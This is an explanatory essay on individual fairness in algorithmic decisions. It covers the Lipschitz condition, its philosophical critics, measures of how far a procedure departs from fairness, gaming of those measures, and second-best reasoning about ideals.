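# When departures from individual fairness can be justified

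## What individual fairness asks

Individual fairness requires a decision-maker to treat people similarly when they are similar for the task at hand. A bank that lends to one applicant and refuses another with the same income, debts and repayment record fails to meet this requirement. So does a judge who gives two matching offenders very different sentences. Philosophers and lawyers know the idea as the maxim "treat like cases alike" and usually trace it to Aristotle. In 2012, computer scientists gave it a mathematical form. They had automated decisions about loans, advertising and university places in mind, but the form fits any procedure that sorts people, including a committee reading paper applications.

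Hardly any real procedure meets the requirement exactly, and any failure to meet it is a departure from individual fairness. Examiners get tired, application forms leave out relevant facts, and a minimum age separates people born a day apart. Some departures look harmless or even wise, while others are outrageous. Knowing exactly what the requirement is and how much it leaves open helps in judging which are which.

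### An old maxim and an old complaint

In Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle treats a just distribution as a proportion with at least four terms: two people and their two shares. The distribution is just when the shares stand in the same ratio as the people's merits. If one partner in a venture has twice the other's merit, a two-to-one split is just and an even split is not. He says quarrels start when equals get unequal shares or unequals get equal ones. He also recognizes that although everyone agrees shares should follow merit, they disagree about what merit is. Democrats take it to be free status, oligarchs wealth or noble birth, and aristocrats excellence, and the proportion is equally compatible with each of these views.

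The legal scholar Peter Westen made the best-known attack on the maxim in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982), arguing that it has no content without outside values and is unnecessary once they are supplied. "Alike" must mean alike in the respects that matter morally. If it meant alike in every respect, the maxim would apply to nobody, and if it meant alike in some respect, everybody would have to get the same treatment. Only a moral standard that prescribes some treatment for some class of people can determine which respects matter, and anyone who has that standard can simply apply it. For example, if a rule grants a pension to everyone over 65, two 70-year-olds get their pensions because of the rule, and saying that they deserve equal treatment adds nothing.

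Another legal scholar, Burton (1982), argued in *Comment on "Empty Ideas"* that this proved too much. He gave the example of a state that makes it a crime to hang the governor in effigy. The US Constitution protects "the freedom of speech", but those words do not settle whether hanging a dummy is speech. A court has to decide whether the act is relevantly like making a public speech against the governor, which is a judgement of likeness. If the maxim is empty because it needs rules, then rules are empty because they need the maxim, and nobody wants to discard both. Two other critics, Chemerinsky and D'Amato, argued that equality does have moral content of its own. Westen (1983) replied in *The Meaning of Equality in Law, Science, Math, and Morals* that the emptiness lies in the very meaning of equality.

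Many others agree with Westen that the maxim needs an outside standard. Schauer, in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, goes further and argues that people ascribe likeness to cases rather than find it there. Under pass/fail grading, for example, a brilliant paper and a barely adequate one get the same mark because the college has decided to ignore the difference. Johnson and Jordan (2025), in *Should Like Cases be Decided Alike?*, find the maxim far from vacuous and conclude that it demands too much. It is hard to see how the maxim alone could determine which likenesses count. Whether it does anything once someone has chosen them is a separate question, which the mathematical version helps answer.

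### The Lipschitz condition

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) starts with a set of people, a set A of possible outcomes (such as admit and reject) and a randomised decision procedure M. The procedure assigns each person x a chance of each outcome, and Mx stands for these chances together. A definite yes or no is the special case where the chances are 1 and 0.

They then need two distances. The similarity metric, d(x, y), measures how different two people are for the task, on a scale where 0 means no relevant difference and 1 is the maximum. The second distance, D, measures how differently the procedure treats the same two people. One standard choice is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences in their chances, taken over every outcome a:

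D(Mx, My) = ½ Σ |Mx(a) − My(a)|

With only two outcomes this is just the difference in the chance of either one. Individual fairness in its exact form is the requirement that, for every pair of people x and y,

D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y).

Mathematicians call a limit of this sort, on how much an output may change when the input changes, a Lipschitz condition.

In *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, Fleisher (2021) describes two college applicants from the same high school with similar grades and test scores. One has a less wealthy family, but the metric ignores this on the assumption that wealth should not affect admission, and it puts the applicants 0.01 apart. An algorithm, perhaps because it learned from past admissions, scores the first applicant 0.9 and the second 0.7. If these scores are treated as chances of admission, D is half of 0.2 + 0.2, or 0.2, which is twenty times what the metric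 allows. With the first applicant at 0.9, the second needed a score of at least 0.89.

The choice of D also matters. Dwork and colleagues consider another measure, which uses the largest ratio between two people's chances of the same outcome (strictly, the logarithm of that ratio). In Fleisher's example the ratio is three, because the second applicant has a 0.3 chance of rejection and the first has a 0.1 chance, so the same decision looks much worse by this measure.

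Many procedures satisfy the condition for any given metric. Dwork and colleagues leave the choice among them to the decision-maker, whom they call the vendor. Their running example is a credit card company that decides which offers to show visitors to a website. The vendor specifies a loss L(x, a), which measures how undesirable it is for the vendor to give outcome a to person x. It then seeks the procedure with the lowest expected loss among those that satisfy the condition for every pair of people. With total variation distance, this is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently.

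In a simple example, a college has two applicants at distance 0.3. It gains one unit if it admits the first and loses one unit if it admits the second. Without the fairness condition, it would be certain to admit the first and reject the second. Under the condition, it does best by making the first applicant's chance of admission 0.3 higher than the second's, for instance with chances of 1 and 0.7. Chances of 0.3 and 0 would give the college the same expected gain and would also be allowed, since the condition limits only the gap between the two chances and not how high they are.

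Westen's charge that the principle is idle also fails here, at least for the mathematical version. He assumed that calling people alike already states a rule for how to treat them. A similarity metric contains no such rule. It might record which people have similar creditworthiness, and one advertiser could then target people with good credit while another targeted people with poor credit, with both meeting the condition. Because the metric determines only who is similar to whom, the requirement to treat similar people similarly adds a constraint.

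Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator to impose the metric or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and did not trust the vendor to supply it. Ideally the metric would capture who is truly similar to whom or, failing that, the best approximation society can agree on. It may consider group membership, which is the "awareness" in their title. Suppose a minority steers its most talented students into engineering while the majority steers its own into finance. A recruiter who ignores this difference and looks for finance students will pick the wrong members of the minority. A sound metric would treat the minority's engineering students as similar to the majority's finance students.

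Nobody has a general method for finding such a metric. Fifteen years after individual fairness was proposed, *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026) still treats finding one as the unsolved part of the problem.

### Equal treatment that is still unfair

Aristotle thought people have a grievance when equals receive unequal shares or unequals receive equal shares. The Lipschitz condition addresses only the first grievance. It caps differences in treatment but never requires any, so a procedure that gives everybody the same chances always satisfies it, as Dwork and colleagues note.

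Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, states the missing half, D ≥ d, and finds it at least as compelling as the original. He argues that it would be plainly unfair to predict that women will reoffend at about the same rate as men if women in fact reoffend much less. He may be right about that case, but D ≥ d is a poor general rule. Airports scan everyone's bags even though some passengers pose more risk than others, and most people consider this fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Algorithmic Fairness* uses this example against Eva's view.

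Fleisher uses the gap to show that similar treatment is not enough for fairness. In his first counterexample, an admissions system recommends rejecting every applicant. It treats similar people similarly because it treats everyone the same, yet applicants who could have done well at college can rightly complain. In his second counterexample, a system that scores people's risk of committing another crime satisfies the condition, and then its makers raise everybody's score by the same large amount for no reason. The differences between scores have not grown, so the system still satisfies the condition, even though everybody now looks more dangerous.

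A defender of the condition could say that these cases are wrong but not unfair. The philosopher Joel Feinberg, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia cites, distinguished comparative justice, where what a person is due depends on how others fare, from non-comparative justice, where it does not. The rejected applicants have a non-comparative complaint, because each should have had a real chance whatever happened to the rest. On this view, the condition was only meant to cover comparative fairness. Fleisher is unpersuaded. He thinks a rejected applicant could correctly call the decision "unfair", and that a notion of fairness that permits such decisions is not much help to anyone who wants to build ethical systems.

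The dispute over the word matters less than what both sides accept, that a procedure can satisfy the condition perfectly and still treat everyone badly. A departure from the condition can therefore be an improvement. If the college that rejects everyone instead admits one of two equally good applicants, it no longer satisfies the condition, but one applicant is better off and nobody is worse off.

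### The moral judgement inside the metric

Fleisher's other main objection is about where the metric comes from. He compares two universities that each use an algorithm to select students who will succeed. The first algorithm learned from past admissions that favoured white applicants, and it still favours them. Its predictions are accurate because racism at the university and in the job market holds black students back. The second university adds points to black applicants' test scores to allow for possible bias in the test and unequal access to test preparation, so a white applicant with 1400 counts as similar to a black applicant with 1250. Race affects the results of both algorithms, and each satisfies the condition under some metric. Even a reader with doubts about affirmative action will probably think the second university's practice is better than the first's. The idea of similarity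 doesn't explain why, so someone has to judge beforehand which differences it is fair to count.

Binns (2019) makes much the same observation in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, but not as an objection. What counts as relevant to a task is already partly a moral question. If two candidates have the same exam score but one sat the exam in a second language, a policymaker may reasonably decide that this candidate is better qualified.

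Eva argues that using a machine to learn the metric, by finding which traits best predict the outcome, only raises the same problem again. The learned metric comes from a second predictive algorithm, and someone must then check whether that algorithm is fair. Using the Lipschitz condition to check it would require yet another metric.

Defenders of the method mostly concede the point but deny that it does any damage. Fleisher himself allows that a metric could be a useful way to collect many separate judgements about fairness, and that the condition could then identify decisions that conflict with them. Dwork's answer, in the Quanta Magazine interview *How to Force Our Machines to Play Fair* (2016), was "sunshine for the metric", meaning that whoever uses a metric should publish it, and people should have the right to argue about it and influence how it changes. She doubted that people could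 agree on who resembles whom. In a later lecture, reported in George's *Harvard professor tackles algorithms, prediction, and fairness in lecture at Northeastern*, she observed that the metric would have to come from a fair system, which does not always exist.

Making a bad metric public does not make it good, so a perfect score on the condition is evidence only of agreement with a particular metric. Publicity still seems to bring a real but modest gain, because Fleisher's first university would have to state in writing that race counts as a difference between otherwise equal applicants. That is much harder to defend than a preference hidden in old admissions data.

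### Groups and their base rates

Dwork and colleagues offered their condition partly as an alternative to statistical parity, a simpler test that requires a given outcome to occur at equal rates across groups. Under statistical parity, a college that admits 30 percent of male applicants must admit 30 percent of female applicants. This is one of several group fairness criteria, and a decision-maker can meet it in bad faith. A firm might interview enough minority candidates to satisfy an auditor, deliberately leave out the strongest, and then point to how badly the candidates it interviewed did.

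Conversely, a procedure that treats similar individuals similarly can produce very unequal results for groups. Much depends on base rates, meaning the share of each group's members who have the trait the decision-maker wants to predict, such as repaying a loan. When base rates differ, similar treatment tends to conflict with parity, and Dwork and colleagues describe a way to relax their condition for the sake of parity.

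### Apparent, excused and justified departures

People who defend a departure sometimes mean that there was no departure at all. Binns imagines a college which concludes that the adversity one group faces lowers its members' scores on the SAT, the American admissions test, by about 100 points, so that a 1500 from that group is equivalent to a 1600 from the other. Suppose the college gives an applicant from the first group a better chance than an applicant from the second, although both scored 1500. Any gap in their chances is a departure if the metric is raw scores, but it may be well within the limit once the metric is corrected. An apparent departure is a difference in treatment that, like this one, looks like a departure only because the metric was wrong. The defence is legitimate but easy to abuse, since a decision-maker who may rewrite the metric afterwards can make any departure disappear.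 This is one more reason to settle the metric in public and in advance.

An excuse concerns whether the person who made a decision is to blame for it. Suppose a loan officer refuses a good applicant because a credit bureau has mixed up two people with the same name, and nothing in the file reveals the error. The refusal was wrong and the bank should reverse it, but the officer is not to blame. "We could not have known" excuses the officer, but it does not give anyone a reason to make the same decision again.

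A justified departure, by contrast, is the right thing to do. For example, a health office in a fast-spreading epidemic might have enough vaccine this week for half the town. It calls people in alphabetical order because it already has the list and a lottery would take three days to organise. Adams is certain to get a dose this week and Young is certain not to, although they are equally at risk. Their distance is 0 and the gap in their treatment is 1, the largest departure the scale allows. If a three-day delay would lead to deaths, the office is probably still right to use the list.

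The office's decision was still pro tanto unfair to Young, meaning that it was unfair in one respect, though other reasons may make it right overall. Young still has a complaint even though those reasons outweigh it. The office owes Young an explanation, and perhaps a place at the front of the queue when the next delivery arrives.

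## Measuring a departure and who bears it

A procedure either satisfies the Lipschitz condition or violates it, and almost every real procedure violates it. The condition is therefore little help to a bank choosing between two imperfect scoring systems, or to a regulator deciding how large a departure to allow. They need to know how large each departure is and who suffers from it. There are many ways to measure a departure, and two of them can rank the same pair of systems in opposite orders.

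*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2024) uses "criterion" for a condition that a system either meets or fails, and "metric" for a quantity that shows how far the system is from meeting it. "Measure" is a safer word for the quantity, because "metric" could be confused with the similarity metric d, which compares people, not systems. A criterion always allows several measures. If the criterion is that everybody gets the same, the measure could be the gap between the highest and lowest shares, the ratio between them, or the Gini coefficient that economists use for incomes. Each captures a different aspect of inequality. Setting a threshold, such as a maximum gap of 0.05, turns a measure back into a yes-or-no test.

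### Three systems with the same average

Suppose a hundred people are equally qualified for something and each of them should have a 0.5 chance of getting it. System P gives fifty of them a chance of 0.52 and the other fifty 0.48. System Q gives two people no chance at all, makes two others certain to succeed, and gives the remaining 96 exactly 0.5. System R hands out the same chances as Q. But ten of the hundred belong to a minority, and in R both of the people with no chance are members of it, while both of the certain winners are not. (In P, let five members of the minority go up and five go down. In Q, let all four of the unusual cases fall outside the minority.)

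The average distance from 0.5 is 0.02 in all three systems. P is wrong by 0.02 about everybody, while Q and R are each wrong by 0.5 about four people out of a hundred, which also averages 0.02. Hardly anybody would call the three equally fair, and other measures distinguish them.

| Measure | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Worst gap between two people | 0.04 | 1 | 1 |
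| Share of pairs with any gap | 50.5% | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Share of pairs with a gap above 0.05 | 0% | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Average gap between two people | 0.020 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Average chance inside the minority | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Average chance outside the minority | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.511 |

Q and R consist of the same hundred numbers, so any measure that uses only those numbers must give both the same score. To tell Q and R apart, an auditor has to know who received which number.

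### What each measure leaves out

The worst gap stays closest to the original condition, which covers every pair. Its great advantage is that nobody's bad treatment disappears into an average, but it ignores how many people are treated badly. A system that gives fifty people 0 and fifty people 1 has a worst gap of 1, the same as Q. In a large organisation, a single clerical error can push this measure to its maximum, so a careful office can score the same as a corrupt one.

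Adding a tolerance ε relaxes the condition to D ≤ d + ε. With ε at 0.05, P passes while Q and R fail, which seems sensible. But violations smaller than the tolerance go unrecorded, even when they form a pattern. If the fifty people P lowers had included all ten members of the minority, the minority would average 0.48 and everyone else about 0.502. No pair would exceed the limit, even though P had lowered every member of the minority.

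A tolerance can also multiply the distance instead of adding to it. Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, write the condition as D ≤ c × d, where c is a constant. Setting c to 2 lets D reach 0.2 for two people at distance 0.1 but still allows no gap at distance 0, whereas an added ε allows a gap even between people with no relevant difference. Among the hundred equally qualified people every distance is 0, so even P would violate the condition for any value of c. Other versions apply the condition only to people within a certain distance of each other.

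A third kind of tolerance limits how many pairs may break the rule. Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, combine it with an added tolerance. They require that, for two people drawn at random, the chance of a gap larger than d + γ be no more than α. Here γ sets how large a violation can be before it counts, and α limits how often counted violations may occur. They chose this form partly because a learning algorithm can guarantee it for people outside its training data. If γ is 0.05 and α is 0.08, all three systems pass, including R. Rothblum and Yona acknowledge this weakness. Their rule protects groups whose share of the population is well above α, but individuals and small groups may still face discrimination. Counting pairs without any γ has the odder result of rating Q much fairer than P, because fewer than 8 percent of pairs break the exact condition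 in Q and more than half do in P.

Averages combine the size of violations with their number, so a terrible wrong to one person can count no more than trivial wrongs to many. The result also depends on which average the auditor uses. P and Q tie when the auditor averages over people, but the average gap between two people is about twice as large in Q. If the auditor squares each person's distance from 0.5 before averaging, Q comes out 25 times worse than P (0.01 against 0.0004). Squaring gives large wrongs more weight, and whether they should count for 25 times more is a moral question.

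Zhao and Ng propose a measure that gives each person a score. The score is the distance between the person's prediction and the average prediction for similar people, with closer matches weighted more heavily. In Q, the measure singles out the four unusual cases, which score 0.5 while the other 96 people score 0. But Zhao and Ng warn that differences in opposite directions can cancel in the average, so a low score doesn't rule out large gaps between pairs. For example, each of the 96 people who score 0 has a prediction that differs by 0.5 from those of four equally qualified people, two with higher predictions and two with lower ones.

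The score is also 0 for anyone who has no similar people nearby, because the method then compares that person only with themselves. A self-taught engineer among applicants with ordinary degrees might therefore seem to have been treated perfectly consistently. Zhao and Ng sensibly recommend reporting separately how many people have someone to be compared with, since people with unusual histories are among those a standard procedure is most likely to misjudge.

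### How small a tolerance has to be

In *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints*, Barthakur and Chamon (2025) tested how much the size of a tolerance matters. They used records from COMPAS, a tool that many American courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. Their constraint was statistical parity between each protected group and the whole population. They trained some models to exact equality, others with a tolerance ε on either side, and others with no constraint, and repeated this over ten random splits of the data.

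A tolerance of 0.0001 gave nearly the same result as exact equality. At 0.01, the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates was noticeably different. Barthakur and Chamon conclude that a suitable tolerance is hard to choose and that imposing the equality directly avoids the problem.

The result is only suggestive for individual fairness. Statistical parity requires one constraint per group, whereas the Lipschitz condition requires one for every pair of people, or 4,950 for a group of 100. Even the "exact" constraint was exact only for the smooth curve that replaced the yes-or-no predictions during training. The experiment does show that choosing a tolerance is more than a technical detail. In a programme with a million applicants, one percentage point amounts to ten thousand people.

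### Where the shortfalls fall

Distance from the ideal alone does not distinguish R from Q. Hertweck and colleagues offer the most developed account of what else to check. They start from theories of distributive justice, which describe an ideal distribution among individuals, such as equal shares for equally deserving people, enough for everybody, or as much as possible for the worst-off person. No real system meets its ideal perfectly, so some people get less than the ideal would give them. We can then check how these shortfalls are distributed. When certain groups systematically bear them, Hertweck and colleagues call this structural injustice.

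This leads to a two-step test in which the auditor first asks whether the system nearly meets the ideal for individuals, then whether the remaining shortfalls fall more heavily on some groups than on others. Hertweck and colleagues think this explains the purpose of group fairness criteria, which is to detect bias in how a system misses its ideal, whatever that ideal is. People usually read these criteria as statements of an egalitarian ideal instead.

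They illustrate the need for both steps with an exam. Among students who all deserve a B, the teacher gives a B to everyone in group 1 and a C to everyone in group 2. If group 2 is small, the Cs hardly affect the overall spread of grades. With five Cs among a hundred students, and one grade counting as one point, the variance is only about 0.05, compared with 0.25 if half the students had received a C. The grades are nearly equal, so they pass the first check, but comparing the two groups' average grades reveals the bias.

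In the opposite example, a bank clerk tosses a coin to decide each loan. Half of the applicants who would repay get a loan and half don't, so equally deserving people get very unequal results and the check on individuals fails. The check on groups still passes, because the toss doesn't depend on group membership and, with enough applicants, approval rates will be about the same in every group.

The clerk's coin toss satisfies the Lipschitz condition, which compares chances, because it gives every applicant the same chance. Hertweck and colleagues instead count the loans people actually receive. Both measures are legitimate, but an auditor has to say which one is in use, because any fair lottery gives people equal chances even when their results are very unequal. The example works under either measure if the clerk instead approves applicants born on even dates nine times out of ten and those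 born on odd dates one time in ten. Equally good applicants then have very different chances, while groups defined by race or sex still fare about equally.

What counts as a shortfall depends on the ideal. If patients need one whole pill to recover and half a pill does nothing, the ideal is that everybody gets at least one, and anyone who gets less falls short. If 95 percent of people get a whole pill and the other 5 percent are all the members of one group, the system nearly meets the ideal but is plainly unjust to that group. If only 1 percent of each group gets a whole pill, the system has no bias between groups but is still a failure.

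Group averages can hide who is badly off. Hertweck and colleagues describe one group in which 95 percent of members are just above the level they need to survive and 5 percent are far below it, and another in which 95 percent are just below and 5 percent are far above. The first group's average can fall below the survival level even though nearly everyone in it survives, and the second group's can exceed that level even though nearly everyone starves. An auditor who compared averages would then send help to the wrong group, an error that counting the people below the survival level would avoid.

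Evaluators also have to choose what distribution of shortfalls would be fair. The usual standard is that shortfalls be equal across groups, but a system can meet it by making the better-off group worse off without helping anyone. Hertweck and colleagues discuss a proposal by Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell to require a minimum for every group instead. If at least 90 percent of each group must get enough, everyone in one group might get enough while only 90 percent of another does. Some people will accept that difference, and others will see it as the injustice the test should detect. Hertweck and colleagues say reasonable people can disagree about this.

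The test correctly faults R among the three systems, but its results depend heavily on the measure used in the first step. If that measure is the average distance from 0.5, all three systems pass the first step and only R fails the check on groups. If it is the worst gap, Q and R fail the first step, and R also fails the check on groups. Combining the two steps into a single score requires setting relative weights for harm to individuals and bias against groups. Hertweck and colleagues call the balance between the two a moral question, and an official who publishes only the combined score does not show how they answered it.

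### Which groups, and what about one person?

The second step needs a list of groups, and the list can't include every possible one. The two people whom Q gives no chance form a group whose average is 0, and in any imperfect system an auditor can draw such a group after seeing the results. Chance can also concentrate bad results in one group. If the two zeros in R had been assigned at random, the probability that both would have gone to members of the minority is about 1 in 110, which is good reason for suspicion if the auditor named the minority beforehand. But if the same hundred people are divided into ten teams of ten, the probability that both zeros land in the same team is 1 in 11.

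Philosophers disagree about what makes a group worth checking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hu argues that a risk score can mean the same thing for men and women, or for black and white people, but not for every group a person belongs to unless it is perfectly accurate. Hedden bases his case for one group criterion on people sorted into two rooms, which assumes that fairness works the same way for artificial groups as for real ones. Eva agrees that the criteria apply to both, though he expects people to care mainly about groups such as those defined by race and sex. Lazar and Stone hold that a history of injustice gives reasons to care about a difference that would not exist in every possible world.

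For shortfalls, Lazar and Stone seem to have the better case. A team that gets both zeros by chance this year has no reason to expect them next year, or from its bank and its landlord, whereas a minority with a history of exclusion may well have reason to. Still, a list of familiar social groups can leave people out. If a scanner misreads pencil, applicants who filled in their forms with pencil share a real disadvantage, although no law protects them. Such a disadvantage matters because it has a common cause that will keep producing shortfalls for the same people. Hellman, whom the Encyclopedia also cites, treats a difference in the balance of errors between groups as a sign of unfairness, not as unfairness itself. Auditors could likewise treat the gap in R as a reason to find out what caused it.

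The two-step test can miss unfairness to a single person. Suppose the teacher is impartial between groups but has a grudge against one student and gives her a C for work that deserves a B. The grading passes the first step because one C among a hundred grades barely changes the variance, and it passes the second because one person is not a pattern. Hertweck and colleagues make the same point about the worst-off person in a distribution, who has to belong to some group without this being an injustice to the group. But the student has suffered a clear breach of individual fairness. The test is for structural injustice, so even when a system passes it, particular people may still be owed a remedy.

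Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025), in *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?*, centre their account on cases like hers. They treat all fairness as comparative. They call a notion of fairness individual if every violation has an evidence set, a small number of people whose treatment proves the unfairness no matter how everyone else was treated. Two people are enough for the Lipschitz condition, so the student can prove unfairness by pointing to one classmate whose equally good paper got a B. Statistical parity has no such evidence sets, because adding or removing one person can change whether parity holds.

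Ben-David and colleagues add that a useful notion should also identify which person in the evidence set is the victim. The Lipschitz condition detects a gap between two people but not which of them fared worse, so someone has to specify which outcomes are preferable. Without that, they show, no measure built on evidence sets could reveal that one group suffers more than another, because both members of an unequal pair would count alike.

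Even when the victims are identified, different measures can give very different scores. Ben-David and colleagues imagine a group of similar people, one of whom gets a favourable decision while the rest are refused. In a group of 100, 99 people can point to somebody similar who did better, so the share of people with a complaint is 0.99. Another measure is the share of decisions that would have to change to make the system fair. Only one would, so that score is 0.01. The smallest change is to refuse the one person who got the favourable decision. An organisation that minimised the second score would therefore reduce its legal exposure from 99 possible complaints to none, while harming that person and helping no one.

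The same two measures give opposite rankings of P and Q. P is better by the number of people with a complaint, since 50 people in P have a lower chance than some equally qualified person, compared with 98 in Q. Q is better by the number of corrections needed, since making everyone equal would mean changing 4 chances in Q and 50 in P. Ben-David and colleagues also suggest a more cautious ranking, in which one system beats another only if every piece of evidence against it is also evidence against its rival. P and Q can't be ranked this way, because each treats some pairs unequally that the other treats equally. Most people would surely prefer P, but that requires judging that many tiny inequalities matter less than a few enormous ones.

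### Good scores by design

The problems so far arise from honest measurement, but a decision-maker who knows the measure in advance can also tailor decisions to score well on it. Räz (2023), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, proves that this is possible for the Lipschitz condition, not only for group criteria.

Suppose an employer scores applicants between 0 and 1, and the scores satisfy the condition. The employer then lowers every score between 0.4 and 0.5 to 0.4 and subtracts 0.1 from every score above 0.5. No gap between two people grows, so the new scores also satisfy the condition. But the change can lower one group's average score more than another's. Suppose there are two groups of a hundred, each with twenty members above 0.5. Group A has sixty members between 0.4 and 0.5 and twenty below 0.4, while group B has twenty between 0.4 and 0.5 and sixty below 0.4. If the scores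 between 0.4 and 0.5 average 0.45 in each group, group A's mean falls by 0.05 and group B's by 0.03.

Räz's other trick, folding, reverses the order of scores within a band. If the employer folds the band from 0.5 to 0.6, a score of 0.6 becomes 0.4, a score of 0.5 stays the same, and scores above the band drop by 0.2. Again, no gap between two applicants' scores grows, but an applicant with 0.5 now ranks ahead of everyone who had scored between 0.5 and 0.7.

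These manipulations work against a group only if its scores are distributed differently from other people's and the manipulator is willing to hurt people outside the group whose scores fall in the same band. Räz notes that squeezing can also happen without any intent to harm, when somebody normalises scores or sorts them into risk bins. In both cases, checking group averages can reveal damage that the Lipschitz condition misses. He therefore recommends using group and individual fairness together, and in some contexts adding a rule that preserves the order of candidates.

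Manipulating the similarity metric is much simpler. If the data identify each person uniquely, for example by fingerprints or a full DNA sequence, a decision-maker can set the distance between any two people to 1. The gap between their chances can never exceed 1, so every procedure satisfies the condition, and Q and R would have no departures. More data about people makes the problem worse, because there are more differences that a decision-maker can give weight to.

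### One error in every office

All these measures cover one decision-maker at a time, but people apply to more than one bank. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a lender whose training data happen to include several borrowers named Jamila who defaulted, so its algorithm learns to refuse people with that name. If the name isn't a proxy for race or anything else, the pattern is an accident. A new applicant named Jamila, who would have repaid, doesn't get her loan.

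Creel and Hellman, whose argument the Encyclopedia summarises, deny that this arbitrary refusal is in itself a moral problem. They become concerned when every other lender uses the same algorithm, because Jamila then can't borrow from anyone. They call this systemic exclusion. Different algorithms can produce it too if their makers trained them on the same flawed data. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) lists other names for people repeatedly losing out in this way, including "outcome homogenization" and "algorithmic blackballing".

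Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse two in every hundred good applicants. If their errors are independent, all three will refuse about one good applicant in 125,000. If they share a model, all three will refuse the same two in every hundred. Each lender's own record is identical in the two cases, by every measure in the table. An auditor who examined the lenders separately could not tell whether nearly every good applicant can find a loan or some never will.

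One can accept this argument without accepting that a single arbitrary refusal is harmless. Creel and Hellman think a private lender that chooses badly mostly harms itself and owes applicants no duty to choose well. Defenders of individual fairness will reply that Jamila has a complaint against even the first bank, because it lent to somebody just like her. But both sides can agree that the tenth refusal for the same accidental reason is worse than the first, because by then she has nowhere else to go. Repeated decisions do not always make things worse, since independent ones can even out a person's luck.

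Creel and Hellman would reduce the repetition of arbitrary decisions across lenders, because the arbitrariness itself is hard to find and remove. Several models often perform equally well overall while making mistakes about different people. If each lender picked one of these models at random for every decision, it would lose little or no accuracy, and an applicant whom one model misjudged would have a real chance at the next lender.

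## Why close to the ideal may not mean nearly fair

One option can be closer to the ideal than another by almost any measure and still be much worse. People often defend an imperfect procedure by saying that it comes close to the ideal, which assumes that a small departure is a small wrong. A regulator who accepts gaps of up to 0.05 makes this assumption, and so does a bank that picks the scoring system with the smaller average departure. Measures of distance can also disagree about which of two options is closer to the ideal, but that is a less basic problem for the assumption.

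### Forty units for ten people

Suppose ten people are waiting for rescue, and each needs at least five units of food to survive until it comes. All ten have the same claim to the food, so the ideal is five units each, but there are only forty units. The group could give everyone four units, or give five units each to eight people and nothing to the other two.

| | Four units each | Five units each for eight people |
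|---|---|---|
| Total shortfall | 10 | 10 |
| Worst shortfall | 1 | 5 |
| Sum of squared shortfalls | 10 | 50 |
| Largest gap between two shares | 0 | 5 |
| People with less than they need | 10 | 2 |
| Survivors | 0 | 8 |

The total shortfall is the same either way, and equal shares do better on the next three measures. But everyone dies under equal shares, while the unequal division saves eight people. Equal shares can come even closer to the ideal and still save no one. With forty-nine units, each person would be only 0.1 short and everyone would die, although there would be enough food to save nine.

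The Lipschitz condition does no better here. Drawing lots for the eight full shares gives everyone a 0.8 chance of survival, and dividing the food equally gives everyone a chance of 0, yet both satisfy the condition perfectly. Suppose there is no time for a lottery, and whoever holds the food gives five units to each of the eight people standing nearest. People with equal claims then get opposite results, which is the largest possible departure from the condition, but this is still far better than dividing the food equally, which satisfies it perfectly.

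### The theory of second best

Economists faced a similar problem in the 1950s. They had shown that perfectly competitive markets, under strict conditions, are efficient, meaning that nobody can become better off without somebody else becoming worse off. Real markets never meet all the conditions. In *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that when some conditions can't be met, meeting as many of the others as possible is not necessarily the best policy for governments.

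Wiens (2015), in *Assessing Ideal Theories*, illustrates the result with a three-good economy. A pound of apples costs $3 to produce and a pound of bananas costs $1, and each sells at cost. A coconut costs $1.50 to produce, but a monopolist charges $3 for it. Efficiency requires relative prices to match relative costs for every pair of goods, and the price of coconuts breaks this rule. Shoppers value one more coconut about as much as one more pound of apples, although the economy could produce two coconuts for the cost of that pound.

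Lipsey and Lancaster showed that if nobody can break up the monopoly, keeping the prices of apples and bananas in the right proportion need not be the best policy. For instance, a tax on apples would distort the choice between apples and bananas, but it might also lead some shoppers back to coconuts, and the gain could be larger than the loss.

Lipsey and Lancaster summed up their theorem by saying that once one condition fails, the best remaining outcome requires departing from all the others. Wiens points out that they proved only a weaker claim, that meeting the others is not necessarily best. Even this weaker result means that once one condition has failed, nobody can tell without further investigation whether meeting one more of the others would make things better or worse.

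The same logic applies outside economics. Suppose the ideal outcome meets three conditions, A, B and C. If A can't be met, the best remaining outcome may not meet B and C, and it may not be the one that comes as near to A as possible.

Hammerton and Patra's *What is the Fallacy of Approximation?* adapts an example from the economist Amartya Sen. All the guests at a party prefer red wine to white, but the host has too little red for everyone and plenty of white. A mixture of the two is more like red wine than white wine is, but no sensible host would serve it.

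The philosopher David Estlund calls this kind of mistake the fallacy of approximation, which he describes as assuming that an option that keeps more of an ideal's conditions must be better than one that keeps fewer. Hammerton and Patra rework one of his examples to compare two patients. One has a sprained ankle and dry eyes, and the ankle rub still helps if the eye drops are out of stock. The other needs one pill for a heart condition and a second to control the first pill's dangerous side effects. If the second pill is out of stock, taking the first alone may be worse than taking nothing.

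Estlund does not think this discredits demanding ideals, and argues in *Precis of Utopophobia* (2020) that a standard of justice can be correct even if no society is ever likely to meet it. In the food example, five units each can still be what everyone ought to have, but it would be a mistake to infer from this what to do with forty units.

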